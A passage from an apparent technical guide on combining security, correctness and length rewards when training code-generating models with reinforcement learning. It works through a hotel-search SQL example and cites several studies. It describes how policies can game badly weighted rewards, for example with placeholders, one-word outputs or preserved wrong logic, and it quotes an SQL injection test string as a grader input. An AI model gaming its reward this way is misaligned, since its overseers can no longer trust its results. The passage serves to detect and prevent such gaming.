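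Adjusting weights also works poorly when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers under a length limit. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

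In the REAL example, the security reward was easier to earn, and the policy learned to use placeholders before it learned to use OR. For code, the same remedy would give credit for safety or annotations only to programs that pass the tests.

### Other rewards for security and maintainability

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, replaced the yes-or-no quality score with a graded one. Their library runs several analysers and computes the score as 1/(1 + *W*), where *W* adds 1 for each low-severity issue, 2.5 for each medium one and 10 for each critical one. Quality makes up 50% of the total reward, the share of tests passed 30%, and correct formatting 20%.

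With these weights, a correct program with one medium-severity issue gets a reward of 0.64, while a program with no quality issues that fails every test gets 0.70. Two of the three models still became slightly or substantially more correct than models trained without the quality score. The smallest, with one billion parameters, fell from 30.5% to 21.7% of tests passed. People who did not know which model had written each program preferred code from the quality-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which is better evidence of quality than the analysers' own scores.

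Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give correctness a weight of 0.6 and the analyser Bandit 0.4. Their functional score rises in stages:

- 0.2 for code that parses
- 0.4 if it also runs
- 0.6 if it prints anything
- 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed, once it passes any

The stages help a weak policy start learning, but a harmless program that prints one word and passes no tests gets a total reward of 0.76, more than the 0.6 given to a correct program with the lowest security score.

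Their pilot tested each model on 20 tasks. The best model passed at least one test on only one task. Bandit reported no issues in any program, including those that did not parse, so the security score was always 1. The pilot therefore provides no evidence of how well the combined reward balances security and correctness.

FALCON provides stronger evidence. Le and colleagues kept REAL's equally weighted sum and changed only the security score. They compared FALCON, which attacks the running program, with REAL's analyser and with SecCodePRM, a learned model that scores security, and also averaged pairs of these scores. The table gives the share of programs that were functional and secure on independent tests:

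| Security score | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Adding a second check that reads the source code did not improve on REAL's analyser, but adding one that runs the program helped considerably, probably because its errors differ from the analyser's. However, FALCON reused prepared attacks during training, so a policy might learn to resist only those attacks.

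Few researchers measure such side effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of code quality, of which only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. Kadam then compared several techniques with a simple baseline: sampling several programs and using an analyser to help choose the best. The trained models and those that revised their code in response to an analyser's warnings clearly beat this baseline only on the number of issues the analysers reported. A combined reward should therefore have to beat the same baseline on measures outside the reward.

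### Code that does not run

A large penalty for crashing can make wrong code look good by comparison. Under REAL's formula, a correct hotel query earns 1, two safe AND queries that fail every test earn 0.5 each, and a program that crashes earns −1. If GRPO compared these four programs, each AND query would have an advantage of 0.33, so training would make such queries more likely. If the crash earned 0 instead, their advantage would be 0. REAL itself uses PPO, which estimates advantages differently.

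Rewarding code for running without errors also does not always help it pass more tests. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GDPO to pass tests and keep its answers short, then added a reward for running without errors. On CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the average share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On TACO, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

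Code that crashes already fails the tests, so a separate penalty for crashing is unnecessary once a policy usually writes code that runs. A weaker policy may need some credit for code that runs, but the credit should be small and temporary.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

With a product or gate, the grader can stop as soon as one check gives 0. With a sum, it has to run every check unless the reward makes an exception, as REAL does for code that does not run. Parsing takes almost no time, and Robeyns and Aitchison's analysers take less than a second per program, so the grader can run both before a long test suite or a series of attacks.

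FALCON saves money by applying fixed rules before using a language model as a judge. The rules settle most cases, and only the uncertain ones go to the judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, this cost $0.085 per example and was 98.6% accurate. Sending every execution record to the judge cost $0.634 and was 88.0% accurate, while having it read the source code cost $1.227 and was 61.2% accurate.

During reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues left out the model judge and treated uncertain cases as secure. They preferred missing some vulnerabilities to repeatedly penalising safe code.

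### When a task has no tests

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, built a reward for 24,000 tasks without tests. In their system, SecCoderX, a trained model judges security, and the policy's own earlier answer stands in for a correct one. The reward has four parts:

- *v* is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise.
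- *l* is 1 if the program's length is close to the earlier answer's, and as low as −2 if it is very different.
- *a*, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, which describe the structure of the code.
- *m* is 1 for correct formatting.

The total is

*r* = *m* + *v* + *l* + *vl*(1 + *a*)

The last term makes most of the security reward depend on keeping the program's length and structure. A safe repair of similar length with *a* = 0.9 earns 7.8. Leaving a vulnerable program unchanged earns 2, and replacing it with a correctly formatted empty answer earns −3, so the formula penalizes empty code without running any tests.

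It does not measure correctness, however. If the earlier hotel query used AND, a safe version that keeps AND scores about as well as one that uses OR, because the two programs have almost the same structure. On two security benchmarks, training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs from 47.6% to 54.0%, while its functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. Such a reward can make existing behaviour safer, but it does little to train the policy to correct a misunderstood task.

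A model judge that scores correctness could provide that reason, but it may make training unstable. When Wang and colleagues used the reward model AceCodeRM on tasks with several attempts, training collapsed. If a builder can write even a few reliable tests, only programs that pass them should get any reward, and the judge's score should be used only to rank those programs.

### A reward for the hotel search

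For the hotel task, a gate is a sensible default because the requirement is short and good tests are easy to generate. The specification reads: "Return each room exactly once if it is of the requested type or costs no more than the limit. Any order is allowed, and the limit is a number."

The grader makes three checks and stops at the first that gives 0:

1. **Running.** The program must complete one ordinary search in the sandbox within the time limit.
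2. **Safety.** REAL's detector must find no injection flaw. A search for the room type `x' OR 1=1 --` with a limit of 0 must also return nothing, whereas a query with pasted input would return every room. The score *s* is 1 if the program passes both parts and 0 otherwise.
3. **Correctness.** A reference query supplies the expected rooms for newly generated databases. The grader sorts both lists before comparing them but keeps duplicates. The score *f* is 1 if every list matches and 0 otherwise.

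The databases fall into four groups, according to the kind of room the program must find:

- a room of the requested type that costs more than the limit
- a room of another type that costs less than the limit
- a room of another type that costs exactly the limit
- a room that meets both conditions and must appear only once

Every database also contains a room that the program must leave out. A few other searches match no room. These searches count towards *f* but earn no partial credit, because a program that always returns nothing would pass them.

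The normal reward is *r* = *s* × *f*. Before training, the builder samples 64 programs from the policy. If at least one earns the reward, training can start with the gate. A policy that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only about a 4% chance of failing all 64.

If none succeeds, training starts with *r* = *s* × (*g* + *f*)/2, where *g* is the share of the four groups that the program passes completely. Each group counts equally, however many databases it contains.

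| Program | *s* | *g* | *f* | Starting reward | Normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted input, OR | 0 | Not run | Not run | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, always returns nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, AND | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Safe, OR, but with `<` for the limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Safe, OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The builder should run all five programs through the grader before training to confirm these values. The starting reward can still reinforce AND when the other programs in its group are worse. The builder should therefore switch to the normal reward once correct programs appear regularly, and no later than a third of the way through training.

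The builder should also keep some attacks and hand-written databases out of the reward and use them to grade the policy during training. In one of Batjargal and Tomuro's runs, which also trained the policy to compare and repair its own programs, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, but the score on HumanEval, which was not used in training, fell from 79.6% to 77.4%. If the hotel policy's reward rises while its score on the reserved checks falls, the builder should stop training and look for the fault the reward misses.
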